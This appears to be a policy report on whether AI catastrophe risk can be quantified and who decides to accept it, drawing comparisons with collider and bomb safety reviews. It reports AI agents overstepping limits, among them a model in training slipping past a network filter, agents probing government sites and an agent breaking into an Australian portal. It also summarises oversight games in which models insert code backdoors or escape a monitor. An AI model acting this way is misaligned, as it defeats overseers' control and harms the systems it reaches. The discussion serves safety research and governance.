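The paper is about scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one that they don't. Engels and colleagues turned this into games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", which tries to get around the Guard. They played language models against each other in both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

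1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about one game in 11.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then to rise steadily, and to level off once the model plays as well as possible. A simple counting game roughly confirmed this pattern. The four main games were:

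- **Mafia.** Five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one secret killer among them before it eliminates too many of them.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, acting as the Guard, picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a flaw in a program. The program must still pass its ordinary tests, fail on an input that the Houdini has chosen, and get past the Guard's inspection.
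- **Wargames.** A model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while another plays its monitor. After five rounds a third model, acting as narrator, decides whether it got out.

Which side gained more from greater ability depended on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved, but Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because general ability helped Houdinis much more than Guards. Stronger Houdinis in that game wrote more flaws that worked, though they did not hide them any better.

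Engels and colleagues used the fitted trends to study a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Every check must succeed, so the chances multiply. In one example, the target is 500 points more capable in general than the first Guard and rated 300 points above it at the game. By their formula, a single check succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two checks succeeds 43% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. With two models in between, that falls to 16%. Longer chains help much more in games that favour the Guard, where they can sometimes raise the chance of success from about 5% to 95%.

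The headline results are for a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game. On Chatbot Arena, people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11 when the gap is that size.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. As the gap widens further, the chance of success generally falls in all four games.

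### From a game to a planet

These percentages support only a weak inference about superintelligence. The models misbehaved because the experimenters told them to, so the games do not measure how often a model would try to escape. The backdoors were often obvious to human readers. In Wargames, the models only had to describe an escape to a narrator, which is much easier than carrying one out. The chain calculation also assumes that one failed check does not make the next more likely to fail, and that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

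A larger problem is that the results could be wrong in either direction, so they provide neither an upper bound on the danger nor a dependable estimate of it. A game between two chatbots may overstate the danger because a real developer has several safeguards and human staff. It may also understate the danger because a real system could plan for longer than five rounds and find weaknesses the game does not include. In the Los Alamos calculation, by contrast, the physicists deliberately erred towards overstating the danger.

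Engels and colleagues largely accept this. They call their work a small first step and suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic tests, could one day estimate the Compton constant, but they don't give a value for it. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark put the probability at 90% after "similar calculations". Two of the games have failure rates of about 90%, but only at the chosen gap of 400 points, and those rates measure lost games rather than loss of control of the world.

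One useful part of the paper does not depend on the games. If developers take the same risk p at regular intervals τ, the time until there is an even chance that they have lost control is

τ × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

With one new system a year, this half-life is about six and a half years if each system carries a 10% risk, and about 231,000 years if each carries a risk of three in a million. A limit on the risk from each system therefore does little to limit the total risk unless there is also a limit on how often developers take it. The collider bounds likewise rose with the number of collisions.

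### Stated odds of an AI catastrophe

Most of the probabilities that people quote for AI catastrophe come from interviews and surveys. The events they describe are not the same.

| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
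| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | The same | 3% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as cited by Engels and colleagues | 2023 | People lose control of superintelligence | 10–20% |
| AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts | 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
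| Max Tegmark | 2025 | People lose control of superintelligence | 90% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

Engels and colleagues add that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers the risk negligible. So people who know the technology well and have seen much the same evidence put the risk anywhere from almost nothing to 90%. All the figures in the table predate the attack on Hugging Face.

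The survey median of 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's reported limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 million times Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The collider figure is an upper bound, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements that can be too high or too low, so the ratio between them does not measure the relative danger of AI and RHIC.

The AI Impacts survey shows how unstable such judgements are, since small changes in wording can evidently double the answer. When another group of the surveyed researchers estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, their median was 10%, although a catastrophe from one particular cause cannot be more probable than the same catastrophe from any cause.

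Even so, the judgements matter, because Kent's rule was to ask whether one would go ahead if the risk were as high as the evidence allows. Nobody has evidence that limits the risk from future AI to below 1%, let alone one in a million, and some of the people building it think the risk is well above 1%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares taking such a risk to a taxi driver offering to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save his passengers five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They would refuse. The comparison leaves out AI's potential benefits, and Jones's model shows that a large enough benefit can justify a risk of several per cent, but it is a good answer to anyone who thinks 1% sounds small.

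### Capability thresholds and risk ratings

Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than a maximum probability of disaster. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels: a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says Astra may have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

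Such thresholds are easier to test than a probability of disaster, because evaluators can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. But what counts as "sufficiently" is left to judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, describes their purpose as keeping risk at "an acceptable level". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promises on OpenAI's behalf to slow or stop when there is "an unacceptable safety risk" and calls for shared rules on when that point has come, but he does not suggest a number.

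Lawmakers have been more willing to quantify the harm than its probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California's frontier AI law. That law sets the harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material".

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results and risk judgements, with each major model. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It reports no sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's own AI development and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The doubling is a number, but it measures how useful the model is to researchers and does not directly measure the chance of disaster.

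Anthropic had rated the risk lower for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, judging it "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, issued three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating, but readers can't tell whether the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold.

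The August risk report has the same difficulty. It argues that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed, and which affects everything a model does, is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then

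0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%

or about 2,700 times Compton's limit. If "very unlikely" means one in a million, the result is 0.4 in a million, which is well inside it. Both readings leave out whether such a model would attempt anything catastrophic.

In outside testing over ten business days, METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had kept to any threshold in its policies, so the rating of "low" still rests on Anthropic's own work.

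On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely continuations.

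One advantage of perplexity is that scaling laws predict it fairly well, so developers could know roughly what a model would score before training it. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the proposal, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. Nobody knows what perplexity corresponds to a one-in-a-million risk, or to any other level of risk.

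### Safety cases

The safety case is the method closest to the physicists' reviews. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments, and the wartime calculation and the collider reports amounted to safety cases.

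OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody fully anticipated.

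According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, and should hide its written reasoning from the automated graders so that the model does not learn to disguise its thinking. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and have a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. By mid-November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

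These measures should make an accident less likely, but they do not show how likely it remains. No major developer appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

Engels and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries have numerical limits, citing American limits of 10⁻⁵ fatalities per hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage in nuclear reactors. The aircraft figure is close to the Federal Aviation Administration's goal for private flying, about one fatal accident in 100,000 hours. The standard for airliners is much stricter. Designers must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight.

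None of these numbers applies directly to AI. An AI model has no obvious equivalent of an hour of flight. Core damage is a serious accident, but it often kills nobody. A limit of 10⁻⁴ a year on the chance of killing everyone on Earth would permit 820,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's adjustment for the number of people at risk would lower the limit so far that no test of an AI system could confirm that the system met it.

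The main argument against a numerical limit is that nobody could show that a model met it. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, for which they have decades of records. AI developers have no such records, and a misaligned model might look for the combination of failures that its developers thought improbable. A company that had to meet the limit could probably find assumptions that gave a low enough number. Even without a target to meet, physicists produced bounds for RHIC that varied enormously with their assumptions.

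Supporters can reply that reactor safety also began with poor risk estimates. In 1975 a US government study made the first full estimate of the risk from American reactors. Three years later a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Engineers kept and improved the method, which is now routine.

Leonie Koessler and two colleagues suggested a compromise in 2024. Companies would state how much risk is too much and use that figure to set their capability thresholds, but would rely on the thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Koessler and her colleagues thought regulators should ultimately choose the figure. Under this approach, companies would not have to approve or block a particular model based on a weak risk estimate. They would also have to explain why they think a model just below a threshold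 is safe enough, which the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not require.

### Whether the risk is too speculative to quantify

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a probability can be justified by past cases, as in insurance, by a tested theory, as in predicting an asteroid's path, or by personal judgement. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no such theory, so only judgement is left. A forecaster's good record on elections would not help much, because nobody can build up a record on events that happen at most once.

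The comparison with the physicists supports much of this. A survey of experts cannot replace past cases or a tested theory, and one can reasonably object to a policy because it rests on a 10% chance of doom.

This does not mean that the risk is small, or that a developer can avoid judging it. A company that trains a more capable model has in effect decided that the danger is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure. A developer that refuses to quantify the risk also loses the usual ground for calling it negligible. The German complaint about the LHC failed because it gave no coherent account of the danger. For AI, the developers themselves describe how the harm could occur and report incidents in which their safeguards failed.

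Evaluators can also measure parts of the problem. They can plant dangerous actions in a model's work and count how many a monitor misses, or record how often a team of models gets out of a test environment. If a monitor caught 99% of such actions, about ten in every 1,000 attempts would still get past it. That figure would be useful, though it would not show how often a model would try or whether a more capable one would learn to avoid the monitor.

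## Who accepts the risk of frontier AI, and on whose behalf

There is no agreed figure for the risk, and the leading American developers judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough to train or release. In 2026 OpenAI itself decided to pause the training of its strongest models twice and to hold back a new one.

### OpenAI's pauses

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restarted each part of the work once that part met stricter security rules.

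According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

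OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of the danger, because it could not rule it out. This is close to Kent's rule for the colliders, which was to assume a risk is as high as the evidence allows. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checked.

The second pause began on 20 September. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links it to agents that had been probing government websites. But Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), which summarises the company's incident report, describes a different trigger. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and got through a badly configured network filter to ask an outside chatbot. (UA.News' *OpenAI resumes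 AI training without internet access* dates this to 2 September. Exame's date fits better, because the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.)

Monitoring software flagged the query within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours because the automatic stop that staff expected never happened. OpenAI, the only party with the power to stop the run, was slower to do so than it had planned. In August it had said that its teams should pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

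OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. It had used its own AI agents to attack its research systems, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes its finding that "almost every one" of the services still connected to the outside world had weaknesses. On 23 October METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, said they had found several more weaknesses. OpenAI may have fixed these before it restarted, but, as Exame points out, OpenAI itself judged whether its protections were good enough.

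The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI writes those standards and decides when a model has met them.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee and the full board could delay a release. Brookhaven had a similar arrangement, but its director answered to the government department that owned the collider.

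### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force from 24 February dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned, as rival nations do, that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

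Less than seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

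Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, the outside evaluators. He wrote that some agreements between companies would need government help because they are "legally challenging", presumably a reference to antitrust law.

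The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down together. But the February change also shows how weak a self-imposed limit is, because Anthropic could withdraw its promise to the public without the public's agreement.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and do

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he too spoke of "employee-like access". The two companies have since interpreted that phrase very differently.

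Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

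Only METR has these terms. Evaluators on a middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission, while those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

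OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and will separately test the company's monitors.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.
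- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors have less access than an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

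The rules on publishing are better than these restrictions suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, and it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, since OpenAI has done only part of what it said it would, while Anthropic has largely kept its commitments.

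Anthropic likens the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can punish or close a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

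Involving evaluators early still matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, so a safety check at release comes after some of the risk has been taken. Collider reviewers did not face this difficulty, because a collider is harmless until its beams collide.

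It is also unclear whether outsiders can review the risks of frontier AI. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Few physicists could check Giddings and Mangano's calculation about black holes from colliders, but those who could did not have to rely on the thing whose risk they were assessing.

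Employees remain an important source of information, but they may be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear makes an approved list of interviewees a more serious limitation, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

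### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls and to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. CNBC quotes Trump praising the executives' "tremendous self-policing". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its four assessors as one way it is meeting the accord.

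Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins" and compares the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman. In both disputes, the people building the technology worried more than the president did. But nobody is known to have warned Truman about atmospheric ignition, whereas Trump has heard the warnings about AI from the heads of the companies building it and has chosen to leave the decisions with them.

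No federal law required OpenAI to ask permission before it restarted training in October. Amodei wants that to change, and in June he published an essay alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic on testing frontier models. Individual states have gone further than the federal government. California requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and in November it sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is also investigating the industry. These authorities can punish a company after something has gone wrong, and a lawsuit may make it more careful, but neither approves risky training runs in advance.

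### What other governments can do

People in other countries outnumber Americans by more than twenty to one. Their governments can have three kinds of influence over a risk taken in the United States: being told about it, being consulted before the decision, or holding a veto.

The European Union comes closest to having a veto, though its leverage depends on companies wanting European customers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in its market to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

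But the power depends on sales, because it was designed to govern products. An agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a computer in Paris whether or not anyone in Europe can buy the model. A developer could also respond to an order by withdrawing from Europe and continuing to train at home. Judge Gillmor's ruling on the LHC similarly depended on the American share of the cost rather than on the risk.

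China has a different sort of influence, because it could build the same technology. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Within two weeks of the essay, however, Trump and Xi Jinping met, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. The channel gives China information and perhaps a hearing, but neither country gets a say over what the other's companies train.

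In the same week, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Council can, in principle, order states to act against a threat to international peace. But the United States and China are permanent members, so each can veto any order aimed at its own companies. The briefing informed the other members, but they cannot impose such an order over a veto.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue in which every country can discuss how to manage it. Any country can put forward experts for the panel, whose 40 independent specialists summarise the evidence each year. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither body covers military uses. A small country without its own AI researchers could learn a good deal from the panel, as it could have from CERN's published reports, but it gains no vote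 on whether to accept the risk. Even the 20 states on CERN's Council had more power over its collider than any foreign government has over OpenAI.

| Party | What it learns | Say before the decision | Power to stop an American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders and board | Everything the company knows | They decide | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | What their agreements allow | Advice at most | No |
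| US federal government | Company reports, some of its own tests | Informal | Not without new law or emergency powers |
| European Union | Documents it can demand by law | For models sold in its market | Sales in Europe only |
| China | Incident warnings, if the channel works | Talks between governments | No |
| Most other states | Published reports | None | No, beyond restricting sales at home |

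### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. Australia was not told until September. ITPro lists the case among several that became known after the Hugging Face attack and mentions a single website. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), published by the little-known French site Le Recul, reports four government systems, but no other account confirms that number.

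No serious damage is known to have resulted, but the risk began in one country and the harm occurred in another, whose government had neither known about the experiment nor agreed to it. Unlike in the strangelet debate, it is already clear how a model trained in California could reach Australia.

There may be an innocent explanation for the delay. After the July attack, OpenAI began to search the records of what its models had been doing, and according to UA.News it has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It may simply not have known about the Australian breach in June. That would clear it of concealment, but it would also mean that a duty to warn other countries, such as the one in the International Law Commission's articles, could not have helped, because nobody can give warning of something they have not noticed. (Those articles are also limited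 to physical harm.)

Late notice did little damage here because the breach was small and Australia could repair it afterwards. The same three-month delay would make notice useless if the harm were irreversible. For a planetary risk, a government needs notice before the training run or test, while it can still object.

### Lessons proposed for AI

Four proposals recur in the writing on the bomb and the colliders, and each has some counterpart in AI.

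People with no stake in an experiment should review it, as Kent, Calogero, and Ord and colleagues all asked in some form. METR's role at Anthropic meets this standard better than anything CERN arranged in 2008, and better than OpenAI's choice of Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks the firm's role looks like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

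The second is to set limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, so that nobody chooses a limit to suit the result. OpenAI partly did this. It published its first framework in December 2023, so when Astra approached the Critical level, the company already had a definition to test it against and a commitment to follow. Without them, OpenAI could have explained the results away much more easily. But Kent wanted society to set the limits. A company can rewrite its own limits, as Anthropic did in February, so they protect the public only as long as the company still agrees with them.

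Bethe's 1946 article, which used no secret data, is the model for publishing a safety argument so that outsiders can check it. AI developers have a harder task because most of the evidence about a model is in training records that could help a competitor or an attacker. Anthropic says this is why it lets evaluators see material that it won't publish. Its reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Review by an evaluator who can see what the company left out is a reasonable substitute for publication if readers trust the evaluator.

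The last proposal, a vote for the people exposed to the risk, has made the least progress. Amodei writes that "society must have a say", and that slowing down would leave time for public debate, but his plan includes no way of asking people. His second step brings together companies from democratic countries, and nearly all of those companies are American. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a stricter demand, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many others, for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute did not specify in the statement which public it meant or how much support would count as strong. If governments voted, requiring unanimity would give the most pessimistic state a veto. Majority rule would avoid that, but neither the United States nor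 China has shown any sign of accepting it.

### The objection that a rival would take the lead

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a pause because they expect a rival to carry on and take the lead. Trump's position rests on this expectation, as Anthropic's did in February. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would slow down only if China could not take the lead, and that he wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft.

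The objection is stronger the longer the pause and the smaller the lead. OpenAI paused for two weeks and then for 11 days, and there is no sign that it lost its position to a Chinese company. Alberto judges that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to catch up soon. If so, the United States has some time for safety work, much as the Manhattan Project did after Germany surrendered. It is much less clear that the lead would last through the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

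His remedy of restricting chips might preserve the American lead long enough for the United States to slow down safely, but it also confirms the suspicion in the *Global Times* that the slowdown is aimed at China. Without some Chinese cooperation, a pause can last only as long as the lead does. Washington may therefore have to choose between a short pause that is safe for the United States and a longer one that both countries could join.

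### Whether the experts have earned trust

A defender of the AI companies can draw the opposite lesson from the earlier cases, that specialists should decide. The physicists have been right in all three so far, and the outsiders who warned of disaster, including Dudley, Rössler and Wagner, were mistaken. If the Large Hadron Collider had needed a worldwide vote in 2008, frightened voters might have stopped a safe machine that physicists later used to find the Higgs boson.

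The record shows that informed people can make sound judgements under pressure, and that public fear is a poor guide to physics. But three successes are weak evidence of how the same method would perform over hundreds of decisions, and an outsider, Kent, had to correct RHIC's reviewers.

The argument transfers badly to AI because it depends on experts agreeing. Physicists almost unanimously thought the colliders were safe, but AI specialists disagree widely about the danger. The heads of the two leading AI companies have also asked for outside checks on their work, and anyone deferring to the people who know the technology best would also have to take that request seriously.
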